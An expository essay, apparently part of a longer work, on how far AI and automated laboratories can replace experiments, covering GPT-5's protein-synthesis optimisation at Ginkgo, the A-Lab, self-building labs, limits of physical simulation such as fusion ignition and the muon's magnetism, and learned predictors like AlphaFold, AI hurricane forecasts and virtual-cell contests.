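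1. GPT-5 chooses the mixtures. Each plastic plate has 384 small wells, enough for 78 mixtures in four copies each, plus controls and samples with known amounts of protein.
2. Software checks that the volumes, ingredients and controls are possible, and converts each acceptable design into machine instructions. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed this check.
3. Robotic arms and a track carry the plates between instruments. Dispensers put 20 millionths of a litre into each well, some of it as droplets that they eject with sound, and the plates usually spend 20 hours at 30 °C.
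4. A plate reader measures how brightly each well glows. Software compares this with the known samples to calculate the amount of protein.
5. GPT-5 receives the results, writes a notebook entry about what they might mean, and designs the next plates.

They ran this cycle six times in six months and used 480 plates. Including other tests, the project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. Only two of the 480 designs had serious mistakes. In one, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, and filled a plate with only two sugars.

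The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39. GPT-5 was responsible for only part of this improvement. Price multiplied by yield gives the cost of a litre of mixture, which fell by about $390. Only about $65 of that came from cheaper chemicals. Nearly all the rest came from using less cell extract and less DNA than the record holders had. The machines dispensed a standard amount of both into every well, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose those amounts. It did find mixtures that gave more protein despite the smaller amounts, helped by improvements that Ginkgo's staff made to the extract and the DNA halfway through. The project did not test how much each change contributed.

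The staff also wrote all the machine protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and solved practical problems. In the first round, copies of the same mixture sometimes differed by more than 40%, and GPT-5 recorded this problem in its notebook. Staff diluted some stock solutions, altered others that were forming solids, and tested the new ones by hand, after which the typical variation was 17%. They also made the final measurements by hand, in tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen. In the robots' plates, the record-breaking mixture yielded only 0.29 grams per litre. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the work still needs experienced operators and that it has shown the saving for only one protein.

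### Correct measurements with doubtful explanations

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials by mixing powders and baking them. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that it works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The robots cannot always recover by themselves, so the system alerts a graduate student, who may log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

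The A-Lab's most serious problem was interpreting its measurements of the materials it made. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described them as novel. The lab had identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. In 2024 Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues re-examined the patterns and argued that none of the materials was new. The predicted structures gave each kind of metal atom its own positions in the crystal. But atoms of similar metals often swap places at random, and in most cases the product was more likely a known, disordered compound with a very similar pattern. *Nature* later corrected the paper, and its title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

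Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call this problem the verification gap: systems can finish a research task more easily than anyone can check the resulting claims. Of 24 systems they examined, 83% had published code, but only 38% had the records needed to reproduce a particular run. Most of those systems do research on computers, where checking should be easier than in a laboratory.

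An optical experiment called AHOIS shows how hard closing the gap can be. In *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected five AI agents to a laser and an optical fibre that scrambles light, and asked what else the equipment could do. One agent proposed that the scrambled light reflected from an object contained enough information to identify it. Another agent, whose only job was to question such ideas, made the first state in advance what would count against its proposal. A human scientist could veto any step.

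The equipment scanned four spots of light across pictures of handwritten digits and recorded 256 brightness readings for each picture. A neural network identified the right digit from these readings 77% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing, so the readings do carry information about the digit. The agents attributed this to complicated interference between light waves from different parts of the picture. But scanning four spots across a picture should produce something like a blurred image even without interference, and a network could recognise digits from that too. The accuracy alone does not show which explanation is right. A better test would repeat the scan with light that cannot interfere in this way and check whether the accuracy changes.

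### A laboratory that builds what it lacks

GPT-5 could choose mixtures but could not change what Ginkgo's machines did with them. Newer systems have begun to remove this limit. Poltorak (2026), in *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment*, describes software that sets up X-ray experiments and adjusts them as they run. In November 2026, *Goal-Driven Autonomous Optical Experimentation via a Self-Recursive Hardware-Software Harness* described an optical system that goes further, revising its own equipment and software during experiments.

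*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this approach. Its system uses GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5. A researcher gives the system a scientific goal, photographs of the room and a list of devices. It looks up or builds a 3D model of each device, and corrects the positions with a camera on the robot's wrist. It then works out which operations the experiment needs and the laboratory lacks, practises them in the simulated room and, with permission, tries them on the real equipment.

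One task was to load a plate into a chemical analyser whose drawer was designed for human hands. The robot had to release a spring-loaded catch, pull the drawer straight out, work out how far it had opened, and place the plate to within a millimetre. Cameras were not accurate enough to guide these movements, and the robot succeeded only after it had force and torque sensors, which let it feel for contact, shift sideways and try again. It learned by trial and error the sort of skill that Collins would expect a newcomer to learn by watching. The language model was too slow to reason through every movement during a chemical experiment, so it saved each successful procedure as an ordinary program, which runs without the model and calls it back only when something unexpected happens.

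The system has also made a part that was missing, a holder for three vials, which it designed, printed in plastic, lifted off the printer and pressed into a stirring device. On another platform, which pumps chemicals through thin tubes, it spent about 90 minutes building a model of the platform's 28 channels. After calibration, the model predicted when liquid would arrive to within 1.4 seconds, for travel times of five to ten minutes.

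The main demonstration made quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. The system planned to test 48 combinations of acidity and the proportions of two ingredients, each in two wells of a 96-well plate. It wrote a program of 236 commands for a pipetting robot and tested it in a simulator before running it. A robotic arm then moved the plate, in 19 stages, to a sealing machine, to a stand where the arm changed its grip, and into a reader that kept it at 60 °C for eight hours and measured its glow. The brightest wells were among the least acidic, at the edge of the range tested, so a second plate might have found a brighter combination, but the experiment ended after one. It tested whether the system could set up and run an unfamiliar procedure, but not whether the system could learn from the result.

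People still did much of the work. They chose the goal, approved the plan, mixed the stock solutions and pipetted them into the plate the robot worked from. They had already bought and installed the instruments and given each one a software interface. During development, they stepped in when agents kept disagreeing or acted on assumptions that needed checking. On the platform with the tubes, an operator had to help decide how deep a needle should go into a vial, because the cameras could not show it. Some devices also failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not tell success from failure. The larger plans, such as a robot that carries samples between floors of a building, exist only in simulation.

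### Where the skill went

Each of these systems took over some decisions and relied on people for others.

| System | What the machine decided | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Which genes to test, and with which chemicals | The model of yeast, the strains and the equipment |
| A-Lab | Which recipe to try next | The targets, repairs and, eventually, the correct interpretation |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Which mixtures to test | The machine protocols, the cell extract and the final tests by hand |
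| Self-Building Labs | The protocol, the robot's movements and the design of a missing part | The goal, the instruments and their interfaces, the stock solutions and approval |

Machines clearly replaced a lot of manual work at Ginkgo, where nobody pipetted the 36,000 mixtures by hand. It is harder to say how much skill they replaced, because the Ginkgo paper has 52 authors, 46 of whom work for Ginkgo, and much of what those 46 know about liquids, plates and instruments went into the laboratory before GPT-5 designed anything. Once a skill is in a machine, other laboratories can copy it for much less than it cost to develop. The Glasgow physicists could not do this in 1998 because nobody had yet put Chekhov's skill into a machine.

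If Self-Building Labs can work out new procedures mostly by itself, this preparation will matter less. We don't yet know how much less, because Bai and colleagues have not yet measured whether the skills it saves reduce the human work in the next experiment. Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed the evidence up to August in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* and concluded that automated laboratories had shown what is feasible under controlled conditions, but not that they could work reliably without supervision.

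The sapphire measurement would be a demanding test. A robot could make Chekhov's tiny adjustments day and night, and it could find the right amount of grease without having to describe it. But somebody would have to give it a way of applying grease, or it would have to come up with the idea itself. After hundreds of low readings, it would also have to decide whether the crystal was poor, the clamp was loose or the Russian result was wrong. The Glasgow group kept going despite low readings largely because they had met Chekhov.

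## Simulating nature from known laws

Urania, the program that designed gravitational-wave detectors, tested every design by simulation. With an accurate enough simulator, researchers can find out what a piece of equipment would do without building it, and in principle they can find out how a molecule or a star would behave in the same way.

A simulation starts from equations, a description of the system at one moment, and approximations that make the arithmetic manageable. It returns the system's later states. Suppose we want to know how fast a skydiver falls. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to her speed every second, and air resistance removes an amount proportional to the square of her speed. The simulation treats both effects as constant during a short step of Δ*t* seconds and then updates her speed:

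*v*(new) = *v* + (9.8 − 0.00324*v*²) Δ*t*.

With steps of one second, this gives a speed of 9.8 metres per second after the first step and 19.3 after the second. The exact speed after two seconds is 18.8, and shorter steps give a closer result. Her speed eventually settles at 55 metres per second.

If a programmer forgets to include air resistance, a simulated skydiver passes the speed of sound after about 35 seconds, and nothing in the output reveals the omission. A faster computer would produce the same wrong result sooner. As Kelly argued, somebody has to check the output against a real fall. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cognitive Simulation* (2022), the physicist Brian Spears says of his own work, "We make approximations in these models."

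A simulation can still surprise the people who wrote it, because they rarely know everything that follows from their equations. In the 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a chain of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They set the whole chain swaying and expected the energy to spread evenly among all the ways it could vibrate. Instead, nearly all of it returned to the original motion, a behaviour that was new to physics even though the equations were known.

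### When the exact answer costs too much

The equations of quantum mechanics describe atoms and molecules very accurately, but they usually can't be solved exactly in practice. Describing a particle with two possible states, such as an electron whose spin points up or down, takes two numbers. Two such particles have four combinations of states, and quantum mechanics assigns a number to each. Every further particle doubles the total, so 300 particles require 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, numbers, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

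Real electrons are harder to simulate because they can also be in different places. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons. A coarse grid with ten points in each direction gives each electron 1,000 possible positions, so it takes 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers just to describe them fully, before any calculation.

Chemists mostly avoid this problem by using density functional theory. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point, determines the lowest energy of a material. On the same coarse grid, the density of salt takes 1,000 numbers to describe instead of 10⁸⁴. They proved that a formula linking density to energy exists, but nobody has a usable exact version, so chemists approximate the part that describes how electrons affect one another.

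The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. It often predicts band gaps badly, and for simple crystals it can be wrong by a factor of two or more. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. A method known as GW is more accurate because it accounts for how electrons shield each other, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, versus the third power for LDA. On a machine that needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, the times would be roughly as follows.

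| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In tests published in 2006, even a thorough version of GW missed the band gap of diamond by 8% and that of zinc oxide by 11%. These calculations also describe a perfect crystal, so to predict the gap of a particular block of silicon, someone would first have to measure its temperature and impurities.

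A chemist who makes the material does not have to solve the equations, because the electrons follow them anyway. In *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute*, the blogger kevinbdsouza describes an experiment as a way of asking the universe to do a computation for us. This describes much of chemistry well, where making a sample can be cheaper than calculating its properties accurately.

But approximations are often good enough. A researcher looking for a new solar-cell material can use a rough calculation to discard most of several thousand candidates and make only the best few. The figure of 2³⁰⁰ applies to an arbitrary state of the particles, and many natural states are much simpler. In 1992 Steven White introduced a method that can find the lowest-energy state of a chain of hundreds of quantum particles on an ordinary computer, because distant parts of the chain are only weakly linked.

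Richard Feynman suggested a more radical solution in 1981: simulating quantum systems on a quantum machine. A quantum computer with 300 reliable two-state units could hold the state that takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers to write down. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that such a machine could efficiently simulate the way many physical systems change over time. Measuring the machine yields only 300 bits per run, though, so the user has to repeat the calculation and can never see the whole state. Most of chemistry also depends on finding a system's lowest-energy state, which in the worst case appears to be hard even for a quantum computer.

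### When small errors grow

For a chaotic system such as the double pendulum, a simple formula gives the benefit of measuring more precisely. If errors double every *T* days, starting measurements that are *k* times as accurate extend a forecast by

*T* log₂ *k*

days. When errors double every two days, a thousandfold improvement buys 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about twenty days. To gain another twenty, the measurements would have to be a million times as accurate as the originals.

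AI Impacts' *You can’t predict a game of pinball* considers an example with three round bumpers, each of radius *R* = 2 cm, set *L* = 5 cm apart. If the ball hits a bumper a small distance *d* to one side of the expected point, the surface there is tilted by at least *d*/*R*. The bounce doubles this angle, so the ball is off course by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, or five times the original error, when it reaches the next bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, enough to miss a bumper.

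For a ball of about 80 grams, quantum mechanics allows errors as small as roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, far below the width of an atom, which the essay takes as the limit. LIGO detects even smaller movements of its mirrors. But knowing the ball's starting position ten million times more precisely would extend the prediction only from about 12 bounces to 22.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply the same argument to any intelligence that is subject to physical law. Their main example is the weather, where they say simulations become worse after about ten days than guessing from historical averages. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements might help even less than the formula above implies, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. In ordinary turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 0.63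 of the time. If observing the largest eddies buys one unit of forecast time, each halving of the smallest eddy observed adds less than the last:

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … ≈ 2.7.

If this argument is right, no network of sensors could extend the forecast beyond 2.7 units. A program that learns from past weather instead of solving equations needs far less computing but still has to start from imperfect measurements.

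Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but climate records give a good estimate of how often it rains there in that month. Heninger and Johnson accept that such statistics are often predictable, though they note that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. People can also reduce the effect of chaos. Expert pinball players, for example, catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that brings it back. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made the same point about AI, saying that one would ask it for plans that do not depend on predicting the unpredictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting people. When someone needs to predict a particular chaotic system, the practical remedy is to keep measuring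 it, as weather services do every few hours.

### When there is no shortcut

Astronomers can predict an eclipse without calculating the Moon's position for every hour leading up to it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems allow no such shortcut. He called them computationally irreducible, meaning that finding their state after *n* steps takes about as much work as carrying out the *n* steps.

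His standard examples are rows of black and white cells that change according to a rule. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, the pattern after *n* steps follows a formula: the cell in position *k* is black when

*n*! / [*k*! (*n* − *k*)!]

is odd. Anyone can check this by comparing the binary digits of *n* and *k*, so a million steps need a comparison of only 20 digits. Wolfram found no comparable formula for rule 30, which looks almost as simple but produces an apparently random pattern, and he conjectured that none exists.

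In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Therefore, if a physical system can act as a general computer, there are some questions about its behavior that no single method can always answer. But this does not show that any particular cell or storm is irreducible, and Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is common in nature remains a conjecture.

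Irreducibility limits how quickly a computer can reach an answer, but the computer can still get there by going through every step. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, therefore reads too much into irreducibility by citing it, together with Gödel's theorem about unprovable statements, as a guarantee that "no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature". Whether an experiment is faster than a simulation depends on the system. A chemical reaction may finish in a microsecond and take months to simulate, whereas astronomers can simulate billions of years of a galaxy's history in weeks.

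Even an irreducible system may be predictable in outline. In 2004 Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks obeyed. They succeeded for 240 of Wolfram's 256 simplest rules, including one that can carry out any computation, but not for rule 30. Duraisamy quotes Wolfram's view that science works in "pockets" of reducibility, and thinks researchers mostly have to find these pockets by experiment.

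### Ignition

Fusion research offers an unusually well-documented test of what simulation can replace. Until 1992, American weapon designers designed a device, exploded it and revised the design. The United States then stopped nuclear explosive testing. According to a Department of Energy brochure (2015), the department's scientists divided the operation of a weapon into steps, studied each with computer models and experiments, and combined them in large simulation codes. The department's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* explains that the laboratories still conduct experiments with nuclear material that stop short of a chain reaction. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used only chemical explosives, according to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the weapons.

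The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, California, is part of this programme. It fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The walls heat up and give off X-rays, which blast away the surface of a small capsule inside. This drives the rest of the capsule inwards, squeezing the two forms of hydrogen it contains until they fuse. Ignition means that the fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver.

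The National Ignition Facility's first campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012). The physicists had good reason to expect success. Science News' *Ignition Failed* recounts that their simulations used more than a million lines of code and data from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions, and that many of them predicted ignition comfortably.

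*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised what outside experts thought had gone wrong. The laser and the measuring equipment worked extremely well, but the targets did not behave as the codes predicted. Physicists had to adjust the simulated X-rays by up to 60% to match the capsule's motion, and they had no physical explanation for doing so. A better description of the capsule material later reduced the adjustment to about 20%. Capsule material also began to contaminate the fuel at around 300 kilometres per second, well below the target speed of 370. The reviewers concluded that the codes were "of limited utility in choosing the next set of experiments". In Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go*, Steven Koonin, a former Energy Department official, said that even after adjustments, the best shots had produced only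 20% of the predicted energy.

The failure came from the simulations' approximations, not from an unknown law of nature, and it took experiments to locate the problem. For years, capsules reached peak fusion 400 to 700 trillionths of a second later than the simulations predicted. Experimenters varied the cylinder's windows, its gas and the capsule, but the discrepancy hardly changed, which ruled out several explanations. Further measurements pointed to the way the simulations treated radiation from the hot gold walls. Multiplying one property of the gold by 0.87 brought the predicted timing into line with the measurements. *Recent Advances in Hohlraum Physics* reports timing predictions accurate to within 100 trillionths of a second, although the simulations still get the shape of the implosion wrong.

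By August 2021, improved capsules and cylinders had raised the output to 1.35 megajoules, using 1.9 megajoules of laser light. The team repeated the shot and found that small defects in the capsules caused large differences in output. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecast based on those disappointing repeats.

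The team ran about 30,000 simulations, varying eight inputs such as lopsidedness and contamination of the fuel, and trained a neural network to predict their results. For each real shot, the team used the network to find which inputs would reproduce the measurements. This took about a million trials, far too many for the original simulator. The results showed how much the flaws varied from shot to shot. The team then adapted the network to a new design, using a few dozen more simulations, and calculated how that design would perform with the same spread of flaws.

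Designers had meanwhile used conventional simulations to choose a thicker capsule for a laser upgraded to deliver 2.05 megajoules. Kustowski and colleagues gave this design a 48% chance of ignition, compared with 7% for the 2021 design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* gives 50.2% for the new design and 17.3% for the 2021 design. On 5 December 2022, a shot using the new design released 3.15 megajoules.

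In *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (2025), Spears, Brandon and colleagues put the forecast above 70%. One success is weak evidence for 70% over 50%, since it favours the higher figure by a factor of only 1.4. Later shots are more informative, and Kustowski and colleagues report that they also matched the predictions. The laboratory could fire only about ten full-scale shots a year, and the simulations helped it choose them well. But the team needed the earlier shots to estimate the flaws.

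### The magnetism of the muon

In particle physics, a simulation has recently moved a prediction closer to the measured value. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. A number called *g* describes the strength of the magnet, and the simplest version of quantum theory gives *g* = 2. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise it slightly, so physicists study the excess,

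*a* = (*g* − 2)/2.

An undiscovered particle could contribute to *a* as well. If the measured value differed from a correct calculation based on all the known particles, physicists would have evidence of a new one.

The hardest part to calculate comes from quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons and neutrons. For the 2020 prediction, an international group of theorists inferred this part from experiments that collide electrons with their antiparticles. Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, announced its first measurement in 2021. When combined with an older measurement, the result exceeded the prediction by 4.2 times the uncertainty of the prediction and measurements together. Many physicists hoped a new particle was causing the difference.

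Lattice calculations get the same contribution from the equations of the strong force, which binds quarks together. They replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. A computer generates many random arrangements of the quark and gluon fields, with probabilities set by the theory, and averages over them. Physicists repeat the calculation on finer grids and estimate the answer for zero spacing. The calculations still need a few measured particle masses to set the quark masses and the strength of the force.

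In 2021 the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration published a lattice result precise enough to compete with the collision data. It was higher than the value derived from them. Other groups then confirmed important parts of the result. In 2025 the theorists adopted lattice results for their new prediction, and Fermilab published its final measurement. The table gives the values in units of 10⁻¹¹.

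| | Largest quark and gluon contribution | Total *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 prediction, using collision data | 6,931 ± 40 | 116,591,810 ± 43 |
| 2025 prediction, using lattice calculations | 7,132 ± 61 | 116,592,033 ± 62 |
| 2025 average of measurements | | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 |

The 2020 prediction is about 260 units below the 2025 measurement, nearly six times their combined uncertainty. The 2025 prediction is only about 38 units below the measurement, or 0.6 times their combined uncertainty.

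This does not completely rule out a new particle, because the prediction is about four times less certain than the measurement, so a small contribution could go undetected. The theorists also left the collision data out of the new prediction because the experiments gave conflicting results. A 2023 measurement from Novosibirsk was higher than the earlier ones and closer to the lattice results.

### Are simulations experiments?

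Scientists often talk about "running experiments" on a computer. Philosophers disagree about whether this is more than a figure of speech.

Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argued in 2005 that experiments have an advantage over models because they usually involve the same kind of material as the thing under study. She wrote that a model can surprise its users, but an experiment can also confound them by producing something their theory cannot explain.

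Wendy Parker replied in 2009 that being made of the same material as the system under study matters less than being similar to it in the relevant ways. A tank of water and air contains the same materials as the atmosphere, yet a computer model may be a much better guide to tomorrow's weather. She also pointed out that a computer is a physical object, so someone who runs it and observes the result is experimenting on the computer, though they directly learn only how the computer behaves.

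According to Eric Winsberg, experiments and simulations differ in why people trust the result. An experimenter argues that the object in the laboratory is the same kind of thing as the target, while someone using a simulation relies on the principles behind the model. He thinks neither method is always more reliable. Claus Beisbart and John Norton argued in 2012 that simulations are inferences, even when they use random numbers. For example, someone can estimate π by scattering random points over a square and counting how many land inside a circle, but the answer still follows from geometry, and the points add no new information about the world.

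The fusion and muon cases support Parker and Winsberg on trust. Data from real thermonuclear explosions did not make the Livermore codes reliable for a capsule about two millimetres wide. The lattice calculations involved no real quarks, yet they led to a prediction closer to the measured value than one that used data from real collisions.

Both cases support Beisbart and Norton's view of what a simulation is. Livermore's physicists could have run their 2012 codes a thousand more times without discovering the error in their treatment of the gold, because every run assumed that treatment was correct. The lattice teams likewise calculated what known particles contribute to the muon's magnetism. To find out whether an unknown particle also contributes, physicists had to measure real muons in a magnetic field.

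## Predicting new results from past experiments

A computer can also predict the result of an experiment without any equations for the system, if it has enough results from earlier experiments. Suppose a radar finds a skydiver falling at 18.8 metres per second after two seconds and 33.7 after four. A simple curve through those two measurements and her starting speed of zero is

*v* = 10.4*t* − 0.49*t*².

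At three seconds the curve gives 26.8 metres per second, close to the true figure of 26.9. The curve accounts for air resistance even if the person who fitted it has never heard of air resistance, because the radar measured the speed of a skydiver slowed by the air. But at 25 seconds the curve gives −46, which would mean she was moving upwards, when she would really be falling at 55.

Learned predictors such as neural networks have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, but they still tend to be most reliable between the measurements they were fitted to (interpolation) and least reliable beyond them (extrapolation). How widely they can predict reliably therefore depends on how many measurements people have made and how well those measurements cover the conditions in question.

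### Fifty years of protein structures

The best-known success is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it can do. To find the shape by experiment, researchers usually purify the protein, crystallize it and fire X-rays at the crystal, which can take months or years. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. The archive's American managers estimate that an average structure would cost about $100,000 to determine again. At that rate, replacing AlphaFold's main training data would cost roughly $17 billion.

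AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs that change together are probably close to each other. A neural network trained on the archive uses this information to predict the position of every atom and estimate its own accuracy. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 typically placed the atoms of the protein's backbone to within about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom. Its accuracy drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives.

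The predictions make some experiments unnecessary, because a biologist who needs only the rough shape of a protein can look it up. They also help researchers interpret data from other experiments. An X-ray detector records how bright each spot is but not the phase of the waves that made it, so crystallographers need a good initial guess at the structure. Andrei Lupas, a biologist at the Max Planck Society, and his group had tried for about ten years to interpret X-ray data from one protein. With AlphaFold's prediction as the initial guess, they solved the structure in half an hour.

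In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with experimental ones. The predictions typically differed from the experimental structures by 0.10 nanometres, while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals differed by 0.06. They recommended treating a prediction as a very good hypothesis. A drug designer may need to test it, since a small shift in one atom can determine whether a molecule fits the protein.

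AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with drugs and other molecules. Matthew Masters and colleagues at the University of Basel tested what it and similar programs had learned about binding. They used a computer to replace all the amino acids that hold the fuel molecule ATP in place in a protein. The programs mostly still placed ATP in the same pocket, apparently because the training data contained so many similar proteins with ATP in that position.

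Predicting how tightly a molecule binds is a separate problem. Boltz-2, a model that researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, approached the accuracy of detailed physical simulations on standard tests and ran about a thousand times faster. It was trained on many laboratory binding measurements. It did well on three of eight unpublished sets of measurements from Recursion. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, said that its system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on complexes unlike those in the training data, but it did not publish the method.

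Proteins also move, and most structures in the archive are snapshots of a single shape. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, predicts a range of shapes for each protein. Its developers had too few measurements of motion, so they trained it partly on simulations and about half a million measurements of protein stability. None of these programs predicts what will happen to a patient when a drug blocks a protein. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* notes that about 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials because of poor efficacy or side effects.

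### Forecasts trained on old weather

Weather services have traditionally forecast by solving the equations of fluid motion and heat. An AI weather model instead learns from past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step.

Since June 2025 the US National Hurricane Center has used such models, including Google DeepMind's. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, says that the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The model can also generate 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for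 the season so far. The model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes an example from the next month. Conventional models initially predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the beginning that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. One storm proves little, but Lowry's comparison covers months of storms.

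Weather suits this method unusually well. The main training set, ERA5, covers about forty years, and one snapshot every six hours gives some 58,000 examples of the same atmosphere under the same physical laws. ERA5 is only partly a record of observations, because its makers used a physical model to combine scattered readings from satellites, balloons and weather stations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. The AI models that now beat physical models were therefore trained on data that a physical model helped produce.

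In 2025, Yongqiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested extrapolation by retraining FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data without any hurricanes of Category 3 or above. When they gave it the conditions that preceded Category 5 storms, it forecast nothing stronger than Category 2. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, it could still forecast them there because it had learned from those in other oceans. A model can apparently apply what it has learned to a new place more easily than to a new intensity, which is a worry if a warmer climate produces storms stronger than any on record.

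Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists still choose among them and blend them.

### Cells the models have not seen

Biologists would like to do the same for living cells. In a typical experiment, they use CRISPR to turn one gene down or up and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so there are about 200 million pairs of genes to test in each of hundreds of cell types. A model that predicted the results, often called a virtual cell, could save a great deal of work.

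The early models were disappointing. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, used an experiment that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. They gave the models all the single results and half the pairs, and asked for the other half. For comparison they used a sum that anyone could do by hand:

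activity with both genes = (activity with gene A) + (activity with gene B) − (activity with neither),

on a logarithmic scale. All seven deep-learning models had larger errors than the sum. Where two genes together did something that the sum would not predict, the models were no better at spotting it than a baseline that always predicted no change.

The next test used genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. No deep model consistently predicted the results better than the average response to the other perturbations did. The best predictor was a simple linear model trained on perturbation experiments in a different cell type. Training on large atlases of unperturbed cells barely helped. This fits Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing, since an atlas records which genes are active together but not what happens when one of them is changed.

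Since then, researchers have argued about how to score predictions. *VCBench* (2026) found that simple models can match the overall pattern of gene activity while making large errors about which genes a perturbation affects, so the choice of metric can change which model ranks first. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has tried to settle this with a yearly contest. Almost every entry in 2025 did worse than the baseline at predicting the activity of individual genes, and the winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics.

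The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict how cell lines would respond to turning down each of 300 genes, given only measurements of the undisturbed cells. This is closer to what biologists need, because many human cells do not survive well enough outside the body for experiments. A team scored 0 for predicting the average response to all 300 genes and 1 for matching a repeat of the real experiment. The median score on the preliminary leaderboard was 0.071. The sequencing company Illumina won the final with 0.44, and the runner-up scored 0.33.

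According to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top teams looked up what had happened when somebody turned down the same gene in other cells and adjusted the result for the new cells, rather than relying on a model of how cells work. Public data already covered 298 of the 300 genes in two other cell lines. Arc's analysis of the leading entries shows where this method fails.

| | Leading models | Real cells |
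|---|---|---|
| Similarity between different cell lines' responses to the same change | 0.77–0.89 | 0.55 |
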